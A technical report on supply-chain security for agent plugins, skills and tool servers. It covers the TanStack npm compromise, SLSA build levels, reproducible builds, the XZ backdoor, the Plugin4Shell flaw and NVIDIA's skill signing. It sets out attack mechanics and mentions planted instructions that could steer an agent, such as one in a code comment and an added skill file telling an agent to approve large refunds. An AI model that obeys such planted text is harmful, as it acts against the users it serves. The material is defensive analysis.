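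A summary can also cover dependencies if the verifier checked each one or matched its digest to an existing summary. SLSA's format has a field for the results, so the summary for the payment server might list 40 dependencies at Build 2 and 160 at Build 0. A shop could refuse anything with a dependency below a chosen level.

Relying on verification summaries means trusting one more party. If the verifier has listed a builder at the wrong level, everyone who relies on its summaries inherits the error and can no longer see the evidence behind those summaries. Summaries suit a company whose own security team does the verifying. They are a weaker basis for trusting a stranger's plugin if the verifier is also the plugin's marketplace, which wants a full catalogue.

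### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious releases on npm, two for each of 42 TanStack packages. All 84 carried valid build records. The attacker stole no npm password or token and did not change the release workflow.

According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, which Tanner Linsley published the same day, the attack began with a workflow that measured how much each proposed change would enlarge the libraries. Anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request from their own copy of the repository. GitHub normally waits for a maintainer to approve a newcomer's code, then runs it in a restricted setting. TanStack's workflow instead used a trigger called pull_request_target, which runs workflows in the context of the main project without waiting for approval. So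 when the attacker opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build", their code ran inside TanStack's build system.

The workflow's author had foreseen some of this danger and given the job read-only permissions. But GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, keeps a cache of downloaded packages, and the permission setting doesn't govern writes to it. All the project's workflows that run in the main repository's context share this cache. The attacker's code stored altered files there under the name that the release workflow would look for next. Two minutes later the attacker removed the changes from the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch. The pull request then showed no changed files, and no malicious code ever entered the main branch.

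Nearly eight hours later, at 19:15 UTC, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned cache, and the attacker's code began to run alongside the project's tests. Release workflows that use trusted publishing have permission to request an identity token. The malicious code took that token from the memory of the program running the workflow and used it to upload packages directly to npm. The project's tests failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the uploads had already gone through. A second merge started another run, and a second set of releases reached npm about six minutes after the first.

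The same token let the attacker obtain a Sigstore certificate and attach build records to the packages. According to an analysis by SLSA's maintainers, those records correctly identified GitHub's hosted machines as the builder, TanStack/router as the repository and release.yml on the main branch as the workflow. Nobody could have told them apart from the records on TanStack's legitimate releases.

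TanStack had no alerts set up for its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher, who posted an analysis at about 19:50. The maintainers could not withdraw most of the packages, because npm doesn't allow this when other packages depend on them. They marked the releases as deprecated and had to wait for npm's security team to remove the files, so the malware stayed installable for hours longer.

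The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. It collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys, then published infected releases of other packages that the victim maintained. SLSA's maintainers put the eventual total at more than 170 packages. These included packages under the names of Mistral AI, which develops language models, and UiPath, which sells automation software. Grafana Labs, one of the companies affected downstream, concluded in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intrusion stayed within its GitHub environment and did not reach its customers' production systems.

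If the shop's payment server depended on one of the 42 packages, starting the agent that evening could have installed the malware.

### Whether Level 3 would have stopped it

SLSA's maintainers say that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build Level 2, and that a platform meeting Level 3 would have blocked the attack. They reject several news reports that the malicious packages had valid Level 3 attestations, and the implication that SLSA's strongest guarantee had failed.

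They have the better argument on the classification. Under Level 3, a build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, influence a later build's environment, or reach the platform's signing secrets. All three happened at TanStack. A record doesn't include its own level, so the valid signatures were not evidence of Level 3. The specification had also included a warning months earlier that Level 2 might be easy to attack.

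The reply may not reassure someone installing packages. If npm's built-in records reach only Level 2, then TanStack's legitimate releases were also at Level 2. A client that required Level 3 would have rejected the malware along with every legitimate release that relied on those records. To require Level 3 before the attack, the shop would have had to give up most of the packages it wanted.

The shop could realistically have required the expected builder, but SLSA's maintainers acknowledge that the two releases would have passed that check, because the builder, repository and workflow were all the right ones. The Source Track would probably not have helped either, because the commits that triggered the releases were ordinary fixes that a maintainer had merged, and accurate records of their review would have looked fine.

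The maintainers also describe the malicious packages' records as accurate, but this is true only in the sense that the uploads came from a run of release.yml on the main branch. Most people would take such a record to mean that the package is what release.yml makes from the named commit. That was false here because the malicious code assembled and uploaded the packages itself, and the workflow's publishing step never ran. Level 2 couldn't rule this out because code inside the build could reach the credential used for signing.

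Developers can reach Level 3 on GitHub by calling a shared workflow that someone else maintains, instead of writing every build step themselves. The shared workflow produces the record. SLSA's maintainers say this moves trust from each developer to whoever controls the shared workflow. That is an improvement, because the shop would have to assess a few shared workflows instead of thousands of individual ones. But an intruder who took over a popular shared workflow could produce convincing records for every project that used it. The shared workflow would also have to avoid restoring files from the project's common cache, or it would let in the same poisoned files.

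The TanStack case shows another limit of Level 3. The stolen token gave the attacker both a signing certificate and permission to upload. Even if a separate, well-isolated service had produced the build records, malicious code that got into the release workflow by another route, such as a compromised dependency, could still have requested a token and uploaded a package. npm would have accepted the upload, and only clients that required the stronger record would have noticed its absence. TanStack complains that once a maintainer has authorized a workflow for trusted publishing, any code that runs in it can publish, and nobody reviews the individual release.

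Some defences outside the build record would have worked. Both workflow runs failed, so an alert for releases from failed runs would have gone off within minutes. SLSA's maintainers recommend such alerts but note that standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded. TanStack considers itself lucky that the attacker's clumsy code broke the tests. A more careful attacker would have left them passing, and the malware might have stayed unnoticed for hours longer. Requiring a person to approve each release, which npm's staged publishing can now enforce, doesn't depend on the attacker making a mistake. Pinning doesn't either, since a shop that had fixed the digests of its payment server and all its dependencies would have kept using the older files.

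The repairs that followed mostly changed workflow settings, which SLSA doesn't assess. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack replaced the dangerous trigger, switched off its caches and pinned the outside components of its workflows to exact commits. In June 2026 GitHub changed its standard checkout component so that by default it refuses to fetch an outsider's code in the triggers that attackers most often exploit, though developers can still turn this protection off. GitHub had already warned about pull_request_target for years.

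### When the missing record is the warning

Build records are much better at exposing an attacker who works outside the normal pipeline. In the attack on the testing company Codecov, one of SLSA's standard examples, someone used leaked credentials to put a malicious file directly into the storage that customers downloaded from. The attacker had no access to Codecov's build service, so could not have produced a record from it. If customers had checked for a record, they would have found that the file had no valid one.

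The axios takeover followed the same pattern. npm normally attaches a build record to releases that go out through trusted publishing. Earlier axios releases had gone out that way, but the attackers bypassed trusted publishing, so their release had no build record. A client could have compared the release with earlier ones, detected the missing record and blocked the installation.

The shop can get real protection by refusing any release without a build record when earlier releases of the same package had one. The shop can apply this rule without judging SLSA levels. It would have flagged the axios releases but not TanStack's. It will also reject the occasional legitimate release that a maintainer uploads by hand when the build service is down, so somebody has to be available to review the exceptions.

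Attackers can adapt to such a rule by breaking into build systems instead of accounts, as the TanStack attacker did. That is harder than using a stolen password, because the attacker had to combine three weaknesses, and TanStack notes that none would have been enough alone. But once someone has published a method, the next attacker needs much less skill. All three weaknesses were already publicly known, and the malware contained a script copied from an earlier attack with the original credit still in it.

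### Proposals to cover agents and their work

The TanStack attacker recorded the malicious commit under the author name "claude", with a fake e-mail address resembling that of Anthropic's coding agent. Git accepts any author name a person types. As agents write more of the code that other agents load, users may want better evidence of which changes came from an agent and what the agent did. Kainan and Hershman, of the software distribution company JFrog, cite Google chief executive Sundar Pichai's April 2026 figure of 75% for the share of Google's new code that AI generates.

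Some proposals would extend SLSA to the agent itself. *Proposal*, posted by the GitHub user razashariff on SLSA's issue tracker, suggests four agent levels. At Agent 1, the developer signs the agent's code and records digests of its tool descriptions. At Agent 3, the code, tools, model and configuration would all need Level 3 provenance. The model requirement is the hardest part because the proposal doesn't explain what a Level 3 record of training would look like. The tracker lists the proposal as done, but SLSA 1.2 has no agent levels. Other proposals are narrower and work with existing tools. In Red Hat's *Who really built that?*, a GitHub workflow signs an agent card, the file in which an agent describes itself to other agents, and attaches a SLSA record of the card's origin.

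The other group would record changes that agents make. Kainan and Hershman propose an in-toto statement whose subject is a git commit. The predicate identifies the agent software, the person accountable for the change and how the work ended, and it can also list the model, the tools, the reviewers and the digests of complete session logs. The shop could use such records to find which commits to the payment server came from an agent session that used an unapproved tool. The model field is optional, though, so a valid statement could omit the fact a reader most wants. The paper describes a design and doesn't report anyone using it.

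A personal draft by the GitHub user arewm takes a similar approach within SLSA's own format. It defines a build type for agent commits, with fields for the model, tools and sandbox rules, and for the network, file and process activity that a monitor observed. The draft had reached version 0.3 by April 2026. *docs(agent-commit/v0.2): document ResourceDescriptor byproduct pattern*, by the contributor tomjwxf (2026), describes how to record a supervising program's decisions to approve or block the agent's tool calls. The build platform doesn't observe those decisions and can't attest to them, so the supervisor signs its own log of them with a key that the agent can't reach. The platform's record contains only the log's address and digest.

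Level 2 lacked the same separation at TanStack. If an agent can reach the key that signs the record of its work, a malicious instruction that takes control of the agent can make it sign a record that shows nothing wrong. Kainan and Hershman also want the session logs kept out of the agent's reach. They add that a valid signature doesn't show that a record is complete or true.

The TODO Group (2026) describes a demonstration called OpenFab, in which an agent writes code from a plain-language request and the system signs a record if the checks pass. A set number of people must then approve the change before it is accepted, and their approvals become part of the evidence.

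All these designs add more signed statements, and a verifier has to decide what each one is good for. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, offers a rule for this. Each source of evidence gets a fixed list of the properties it is in a position to establish, and the verifier counts only those:

```
trusted properties = properties claimed ∩ properties the source can establish
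```

For example, a test program can establish that the tests passed but not that a person approved the release. Koch's design takes SLSA and in-toto records as inputs without changing them, and Koch does not claim that it has proved better in production. Under this rule, npm's build records for TanStack could establish which workflow run a package came from, but not that the package was a faithful product of the source code, because at Level 2 the code running inside the build could sign for something else.

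## Rebuilding software independently to check it

An organization that relies on a build record has to trust the platform that signed it. The alternative is to rebuild the package from source and compare the result with the published file, which works only if the build is reproducible. A build is reproducible, according to the definition in *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies of its output.

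If the payment server's build is reproducible, the shop can check out the commit named in the build record, run the same commands with the same tools and get the same digest on its own machine. It then no longer has to trust GitHub's account of the build, though the record still helps it find the right commit. SLSA's maintainers note that a rebuild on separate machines would not have used TanStack's poisoned cache, so its output would not have matched the malicious packages.

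### Agreement among rebuilders

The shop can leave the rebuilding to other organizations, called rebuilders, which sign the resulting digests. If the shop's client requires matching digests from two of three rebuilders, an attacker who controls the original build platform would also have to take over two rebuilders and make both produce the same altered file.

The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes this kind of checking, describes one such client, repro-threshold, for the Linux distribution Debian. It intercepts every package download and requests a signed result from two independent rebuilders before allowing the installation. Levsen counts five or six rebuilders for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora, and wants more people to run them so that nobody has to trust Levsen alone.

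Rebuilders can still agree on a bad file if they share a weakness. If the payment server's source names a malicious dependency, every rebuilder will download it and build the same malicious package. A compromised compiler has the same effect if they all use it. Agreement therefore rules out tampering on one platform, but not tampering with something all the platforms use.

### Why honest builds differ

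Most differences between two builds have innocent causes:

| Cause | What happens | Usual fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timestamps | The archive records when the build wrote each file. | Set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a variable that gives build tools one fixed time, often that of the source commit. |
| File order | Another machine lists the same files in a different order. | Sort the list before packaging. |
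| Build paths | The output contains the name of a folder on the build machine. | Build in a folder with a fixed name, or remove the path. |
| Unpinned dependencies | The installer picks a newer compiler or library. | Record exact versions, including those of the build tools. |
| Random values | The build puts random bytes into the program. | Generate them when the program starts. |

On the registries where programmers publish packages, other causes are more common than timestamps, which Levsen blames above all. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 packages that did not rebuild identically. Of the 185 causes they identified, 47 were different versions of tools or dependencies and only 18 were timestamps. For example, the Python package tidesurf was originally built with version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python into C, but was rebuilt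 with version 3.2.6, which generated different C code.

Another 66 causes came from release workflows that edited the source or generated extra files before packaging. Solarin and colleagues tried rerunning the original workflows for 210 packages, but this improved the result for only five.

### The record in Linux distributions

Debian builds packages on its own machines and records each build environment, so rebuilders know what to recreate. In May 2026, Levsen reported that rebuilders had made bit-for-bit copies of 97.2% of the packages for standard PC processors in forky, the release due in 2027, and 98.3% of those that run on any processor. For the previous release, trixie, the figures were 95.6% and 91.7%.

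Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that since May 9, Debian's software has blocked new packages that rebuilders cannot reproduce and updates that break a package's reproducibility. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now. According to Reproducible Builds, 95.4% of forky packages also passed a Debian stress test that varies the build environment. Gevers considers this test less important to users than whether the files they install can be reproduced.

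Reproducibility varies more among other distributions. The Nix package collection reached 93% in 2024, and the Android app repository IzzyOnDroid reached two thirds in June 2026. Arch Linux now offers a reproducible container image, but its developers had to remove the package manager's keys, so the package manager doesn't work until the user restores them (Reproducible Builds, April 2026).

### The record on npm, PyPI and crates.io

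Authors on npm and PyPI build their packages wherever they like, and the registry keeps no full description of the build. Google's OSS Rebuild tries to supply one for npm, PyPI and crates.io. It infers likely build instructions from the published package, runs them and compares the result with that package. If the two match, Google publishes a signed build record. Suozzo (2025), in *Introducing OSS Rebuild*, says these records meet SLSA Build Level 3 and require nothing from the package's author. Google rebuilds only the most popular packages.

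Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, ran OSS Rebuild on 10,449 releases of popular Python packages, leaving out those with compiled components, which are harder to reproduce. The tool built 5,908 of them (56.5%), but only 1,131 of those builds (19.1%, or about 11% of all the releases) were identical to the file on PyPI.

*Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) found that 98.28% of Python packages in the Nix collection were reproducible in April 2023, up from 27.64% in December 2017, so the Python language itself does not prevent reproducible builds. Nix controls the whole build environment and compares its own builds with each other, whereas someone rebuilding a PyPI package has to guess how the author built it.

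Results look better when the comparison ignores harmless differences. Solarin and colleagues accept three kinds of match: identical archives, archives whose files are identical once details such as timestamps are set aside, and archives that differ only in listed metadata that doesn't affect the code. For packages without a build record, their automatic system had these results:

| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matches as a share of all packages tried |
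| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

Even these figures make the registries look better than they are, because the sample excludes packages with no link to a public repository, which make up between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry. However, a person willing to work out each project's build by hand would verify more packages.

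npm packages with a build record did better, with about 53% matching. But when Solarin and colleagues ignored the records and searched for the source commit by other means, the share fell by only 1.5 percentage points. The likely explanation is that projects that publish records also tend to have more orderly builds.

Rebuilding from the commit named in a record can produce the wrong version. For version 1.5.2 of the Python package freezegun, the record named the commit that started the release workflow, but the workflow changed the version number in a later commit. Dietrich and White's other rebuilding tool, macaron, used the commit in the record and built version 1.5.1.

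### How much difference to ignore

With so few identical files, a rule that raised an alarm at every difference would mostly produce false alarms, and engineers would soon stop reading them. Dietrich and White wrote a tool, daleq4py, that reduces each package to a simplified description and compares the descriptions:

```
A and B are equivalent if normalise(A) = normalise(B)
```

The tool's rules remove details such as the name of a recognized build tool and the comments and formatting in Python code. The tool accepted 78.9% (4,374) of the 5,541 OSS Rebuild results for which Dietrich and White had confirmed that the source matched.

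An attacker could try to hide a malicious change in something the rules remove. Dietrich and White think this worry is largely unjustified because their rules are meant to remove only what cannot affect behaviour, though they concede that people, not a proof checker, reviewed those rules. Their answer is convincing for ordinary programs, since Python never executes comments, but less convincing for packages that a coding agent reads. An instruction planted in a comment could influence the agent, and daleq4py would still report the two packages as equivalent. Anyone who rebuilds packages for agents should compare the text as strictly as the code.

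### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a compression program whose library many Linux systems load into SSH, the service for remote login. In spring 2024, Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that SSH logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. According to *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025), a maintainer using the name Jia Tan had spent three years preparing the backdoor.

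The backdoor's code was in the public git repository, disguised as two compressed test files. The script build-to-host.m4, which extracted this code and put it into the library, was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that distributions download and build. A check could compare the repository, the release archive and the finished library.

Reproducing the build from the archive would not have exposed the XZ backdoor. Anyone who rebuilt the library that way would have run the same script and got the same malicious file, so their copy would have matched the original.

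Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the script, but among many legitimate differences. Release archives often contain generated files that developers don't keep in git. The archive for XZ's later, clean version 5.8.1, for example, adds a configuration script of more than 26,000 lines and dozens of other files. Kekalainen, a Debian developer, concludes in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* that a diligent packager would not have noticed the malicious script. A new file with that name was normal, and the only visible clue was its serial number of 30, when genuine copies had numbers around 3 to 5.

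Comparing the library with one built from the repository would have been more revealing. The repository didn't contain the script, so the second library would have had no backdoor. Malka proposes this kind of check for the NixOS distribution, rebuilding suspect packages from independently obtained source archives and requiring identical output. The check can be automated and doesn't require anyone to understand the script. But a mismatch is a useful warning only if untampered builds from the two sources normally match.

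Distributions do not yet check this routinely. Debian's auditing service, debaudit, compares its source packages with the original releases and with git. According to the mailing-list message *Include git commit id and git tree id* (2026), the service could not match about 8% of the original source archives in Debian's development version to the upstream ones, and it could trace only about 75% of source packages to git. In *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025), Josefsson suggests that projects either stop publishing archives that differ from their repositories or publish a recipe that others can use to reproduce them.

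None of these comparisons would have helped if Jia Tan had committed the script to the repository as well. The repository, archive and library would all have matched, and only a reviewer could have found the backdoor. Another defence is to restrict what a build can do. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) shows that a sandbox that isolates the phases of a build from one another would have kept the backdoor out of the library.

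### Rebuilding what an agent loads

The payment server runs on the shop's machine and comes from npm, so the shop can try to rebuild it. The shop checks out the commit, installs the recorded versions of the tools, creates the package and compares every file with the published one. Google probably hasn't published a rebuild result for such an obscure package. The author can make a successful rebuild more likely by pinning the versions of the build tools and keeping all build steps in the package's own files, where a rebuilder can find them, instead of in the release workflow.

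The dependencies are a bigger obstacle. If packages matched at Debian's rate of about 98%, a client that required a match would reject about 4 of the payment server's 200 dependencies. At the 27% rate for npm packages without build records, it would reject about 146, and the server wouldn't install. For now, the shop could treat a matching rebuild as a reason to trust a package, and investigate when a package that used to match stops matching.

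The refund skill is plain text, so it has no build to repeat. The shop compares the installed folder with the same folder at the expected commit, and any difference, even one word in SKILL.md, needs an explanation. If the folders match, the shop has what the author committed, but somebody still has to read it. A skill that includes a compressed or machine-generated script has a build step, even if the author keeps the finished script in the repository. Many GitHub Actions, the reusable components of build workflows, also keep built JavaScript files in their repositories. Reproducible Builds' April report describes a project by Eric Cornelissen that rebuilds these files and compares them with the repository copies.

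The shop can't check its adapter by rebuilding it, because repeated training runs rarely produce identical weights.

Rebuilding doesn't work for the remote customer-database server either. Even if its operator published the source and anyone could reproduce the build, the shop couldn't tell whether the operator was running that build. To address a similar problem, volunteers who run relays for the Tor anonymity network have suggested giving each relay a security chip that reports a digest of the software the machine started. Anyone could then rebuild that software from a published recipe and compare digests. A tool server's operator could offer the same evidence, but the shop's client would have to be able to check it.

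## What skill and plugin formats record about origin, and what agents check on installation

The refund plugin passes through its author's repository, a marketplace's catalogue and the client on the shop's machine before it reaches the agent. At each stage, someone could record where the files came from or check them against an earlier record. The main safeguard today is a commit identifier in the catalogue, which specifies the exact files to install. In 2026, researchers found that four popular coding agents used this identifier without confirming that they had received those files.

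### What the author writes down

The refund skill's SKILL.md must have a name and description, and can also include a licence and a free-form metadata field. The metadata typically holds the author's name and a version number. These are plain text, and the agent doesn't check them against anything, so someone who copies the folder and changes the instructions can leave the original author's name in place.

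The plugin around the skill has its own manifest, plugin.json. Under Agent Plugins 1.0 it needs only a format version and a name, but the author can add a few more details:

```
format:      Agent Plugins 1.0.0
name:        refund-helper
version:     2.0.0
author:      Example Dev
repository:  example-dev/refund-tools
```

According to GitHub's *CLI plugin reference*, Copilot CLI, the company's command-line coding agent, rejects a plugin with such a manifest if the plugin targets a version of the format that the client doesn't support. The client also requires a name of at most 64 characters, using only lowercase letters, digits, hyphens and periods. These rules don't require it to compare the repository field with the place the files came from, so a plugin can name a repository that its author has never worked on. Two strangers can also both call their plugins refund-helper, because the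 naming rules don't tie a name to an account.

The manifest has no field for a digest or a signature. If the author adds one at the top level, Copilot CLI reports an unknown field and ignores it. The author could put a digest in the extensions field, which holds data for particular clients, but only a client written to look for it there would use it. A digest inside the package is weak evidence because whoever changes the files can change the digest too. A digest is useful only if it is signed or comes from somewhere the attacker can't edit.

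### What the marketplace adds

The marketplace is a better place for such a record, since its maintainer is usually a different person from the plugin's author. Its catalogue is a file named marketplace.json, in which every entry has a name and a source. The source can be a folder in the marketplace's own repository or a separate repository elsewhere. The entry for the refund plugin might look like this:

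```
name: refund-helper
source:
  repo: example-dev/refund-tools
  ref:  v2.0.0
  sha:  7be1...  (40 characters)
```

The ref is a branch or tag, which the plugin's author can later move to different files. The sha is a commit identifier that Git computes from the files, their history and the commit message. It works as a digest of the whole repository at one moment, so an entry with a sha pins the plugin to one set of files.

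Accounts differ on whether marketplaces pin each plugin to a commit. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, writes as though they all do. In GitHub's reference, however, the commit's sha is an optional field, added only around July 2026 according to the release notes *github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0*. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the security company's own account of the flaw that Constantin reports, helps to reconcile the two. It describes reviewing and pinning as the practice of organizations that go beyond community marketplaces, and adds that most enterprises install from community ones. Careful marketplaces therefore pin, but the software doesn't require it, so anyone installing a plugin has to look for the sha in marketplace.json to see whether it is pinned.

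Even a pinned entry can change, because the marketplace's maintainer controls the pin. If the maintainer replaces 7be1 with a newer commit, a client with automatic updates will install the newer files, which the shop's review did not cover. Copilot CLI updates plugins from its built-in marketplace at the start of each session in a trusted folder. For other marketplaces, the user or an administrator has to turn automatic updates on. GitHub specifies that the client ignores attempts to do this from a repository's own settings file. Otherwise, a stranger's project could change the update policy of everyone who opened it.

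The shop can keep control by running its own small marketplace, where the entry names the commit the shop reviewed. This pins the skill and mcp.json to that commit, but not the payment server, which is a separate download from npm. The reviewer therefore also has to check that the startup command names an exact version of the server.

### Names and packages in the MCP Registry

The payment server's author can also list it in the official MCP Registry, a public index of tool servers. The Registry stores a file called server.json, not the server's code. The file specifies which package clients should install or which web address they should connect to, and what settings the server needs.

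When somebody submits an entry, the Registry checks that they are entitled to use the name. Only a person who logs in to GitHub as example-dev can publish under io.github.example-dev, and a company that wants a name based on its web domain has to prove that it controls the domain. The Registry also reads the npm package to confirm that its mcpName field matches the server's Registry name. Other package types have their own versions of this second check, such as Python, where the author puts the name in the package's README.

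These two checks stop a stranger from listing a server under the author's prefix or presenting the author's package as their own. Neither ties the entry to particular bytes, because a digest is optional for npm packages. An attacker who controls the author's GitHub and npm accounts also passes both checks.

The shop gets this protection only if its client finds the server through the Registry. The refund plugin bypasses the Registry because the command in mcp.json fetches the package directly from npm. A lookalike package with no Registry entry would install just as easily.

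### A catalogue with room for evidence

The Agent Card Working Group's *AI Catalog*, a draft specification, proposes one list format for many kinds of artifact, including MCP servers, plugins and datasets. It points out that server.json has no place for a publisher's verified identity or for evidence of origin. To fill the gap, the draft defines an optional record called a Trust Manifest, which sits beside an entry in the catalogue. For the refund plugin it could contain:

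```
identity:     urn:example-dev:plugin:refund-helper
attestation:  signed statement that example-dev is the publisher
provenance:
  published from:  example-dev/refund-tools
  digest:          sha256:5d20...
signature:    example-dev's signature over this record
```

A client first compares the identity with the identifier in the catalogue entry and rejects the record if they differ. It then finds the publisher's public key, verifies the signature, downloads the plugin and compares its digest with the one in the record.

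Every part of this is optional, including verification. A catalogue that lists only names, types and addresses meets the lowest of the draft's three conformance levels, and a client that ignores Trust Manifests also conforms.

The signature covers the Trust Manifest but not the catalogue entry around it, which contains the download address, the version and the publisher's display name. An intruder who can edit the catalogue could therefore change the download address without invalidating the signature. Only the digest would reveal the change, and a publisher may leave the digest out.

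The draft's example of a Claude Code plugin would fail the draft's rules. Clients must reject digests shorter than SHA-256, but the example gives a git commit identifier labelled SHA-1. Correcting the label would not be enough, because the verification procedure is also unclear for this example. Clients verify an artifact by fetching it from its address and computing a digest, which is clear for a single file. The example's address leads to a git repository, and the draft doesn't define which bytes of a repository to hash. MCP servers have a related problem because their entries lead to server.json. A matching digest would show that this description is intact, but would not cover the package it names.

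The formats compare as follows:

| Format | Publisher's identity | Digest of the files | Signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Skills | Free text | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Agent Plugins 1.0 | Free text | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| MCP Registry | Checked against a GitHub account or web domain at publication | Optional for npm packages | None required |
| AI Catalog (draft) | Optional signed statement | Optional | Optional, over the trust record only |

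### Why the plugin format leaves trust to each client

Agent Plugins omits trust by design. Kirschner describes version 1.0 as a small common minimum and says the steering committee requires any new feature to have a concrete use across several clients, with evidence that the people who build those clients will give it the same meaning. Hooks failed this test because there is no agreement yet across clients on how they behave or how to secure them. Kirschner adds that finding a package is separate from trusting it.

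This is a reasonable way to get competing companies to agree. Compatible clients include VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Kiro. If each interpreted a signature field differently, the field could give users false confidence. A bank and a hobbyist also have good reasons to trust different publishers.

But the designers could have specified where a signature and a list of digests belong in the format, and still let each client choose whose signatures to accept. Without a standard place for the signature, an author who signs a plugin can't expect any client to find it, and so has little reason to sign. Users also can't tell which checks a client makes from its compatibility with the format.

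Another drawback is that each company has to write its own security checks. In the flaw that AIR found, four companies had separately built the same small check and all omitted the same step. AIR discovered the flaw in May 2026, before the release of Agent Plugins 1.0, so the shared format didn't cause it. A common rule and test might have prevented it.

### Plugin4Shell: the comparison that four agents left out

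AIR published the flaw on September 17, 2026, under the name Plugin4Shell. It affected Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

To install a pinned plugin safely, a client has to read the commit identifier from the catalogue, request that commit from git, and check that the files it receives belong to that commit. The four clients skipped the check. Because git can interpret a name in more than one way, somebody who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return other files, and the client would still report that it had installed the pinned commit.

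The missing step is short:

```
expected = commit identifier in the catalogue
actual   = commit identifier of the files on disk

if actual ≠ expected: stop the installation
```

Constantin describes the fix as one line of code. It works because an attacker can't practically give altered files the same identifier as the reviewed ones, even though they can give files misleading names.

An attacker needed control of the plugin's repository. A dishonest author would already have it, and someone else could gain it through a stolen maintainer account or a transfer of the repository. The victim needed only to have the plugin installed from a marketplace they trusted. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because a client that updates plugins automatically would fetch the malicious version without the user doing anything, and the new code would run with that user's access.

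The marketplace couldn't fully protect its users, because the client fetches the plugins. AIR concedes that a marketplace could block the form of the attack that worked on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, which doesn't allow the kind of name the attack requires. This would not have protected users of Gemini CLI, which had a variant of the flaw. The concession weakens AIR's headline claim that the flaw affected millions of agents, because many of them presumably loaded only plugins hosted on GitHub, which were not open to the attack outside Gemini CLI. AIR also has a commercial interest, since it sells a plugin marketplace that it says was unaffected.

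Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' public pages, and Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) covers Copilot CLI's later releases. The position in early December 2026 is:

| Product | Status | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Anthropic released this version on June 16 and confirmed the fix to AIR the next day. The release notes don't mention it. |
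| OpenAI Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The public list of changes includes the check. AIR verified the fix on August 12. |
| GitHub Copilot | No announced fix | GitHub had announced none by October 6. Notes for Copilot CLI 1.0.117-0 to 1.0.118-2, from November 25 to 28, list other plugin fixes but not this one. |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring the product and moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June. |

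GitHub may have fixed the flaw in Copilot without announcing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Until GitHub confirms a fix, the shop should assume the flaw remains. GitHub's reference still describes pinned installations as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", but that is true only if the client makes the missing comparison.

The quiet repairs create a problem for anyone who manages many computers. As of September 18, the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier that security scanners use to find vulnerable software, and none of the four companies had published an advisory. Digital Matters still found neither when it checked again later that month. A scanner that relies on CVE numbers would therefore not flag an old copy of Claude Code, and an administrator reading the release notes would see no urgent reason to update it.

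If the shop uses Copilot, it can avoid the vulnerable step by copying the reviewed plugin into a folder of its own marketplace repository, so the client doesn't have to fetch a pinned commit from a stranger's repository. Alternatively, the shop could check a signature over the plugin's files. This check would have exposed the switched files in all four products, however git had interpreted the request, because it depends on the bytes that arrived.

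### NVIDIA's signed skills

NVIDIA, the chip maker, signs the agent skills it publishes, and has documented the most complete system of this kind. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes the steps before release:

1. The author writes the skill with a narrow purpose and declares which permissions it needs, such as network or file access. The author also supplies a set of test tasks.
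2. A program called SkillEvaluator checks the skill's format and licence, looks for personal data and suspicious Unicode characters, and runs a security scanner, SkillSpector. A skill can fail outright here.
3. SkillEvaluator compares the skill with others in the catalogue, so that nobody publishes the same capability twice under different names.
4. Agents attempt the test tasks in a sandbox, both with the skill and without it. The difference in their scores measures what the skill contributes, and a skill that doesn't help isn't ready for release.
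5. The author completes a skill card, which names the owner and describes the intended use, the expected output and the known risks. Somebody else reviews it.
6. NVIDIA signs the finished folder and publishes the signature with it.

Most of these steps examine content and behaviour, and the signature then ties the results to exact files. As with an adapter's test results, the scores apply only to the model the testers used.

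By default, the signature covers every file in the folder, but SkillSpector's scan leaves out evaluation files and certain other material. A harmful instruction in an evaluation file could therefore be validly signed without being scanned. The agent would read it only if the skill's instructions or scripts led it to that file.

NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains how a user checks a signed skill. The signature is a separate file, skill.oms.sig, at the top of the skill's folder. It follows the OpenSSF Model Signing format, which uses a signed list of digests to cover a whole directory. The user runs a free verification program on the skill's folder, the signature file and NVIDIA's certificate. The program compares the folder with the signed list and checks that the signature leads back to the certificate.

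Suppose the refund skill has a valid signature, and somebody then adds a file, references/vip-refunds.md, with an instruction to approve every refund above a certain amount. The original files are unchanged, so their digests still match, but strict verification fails because the new file isn't on the signed list.

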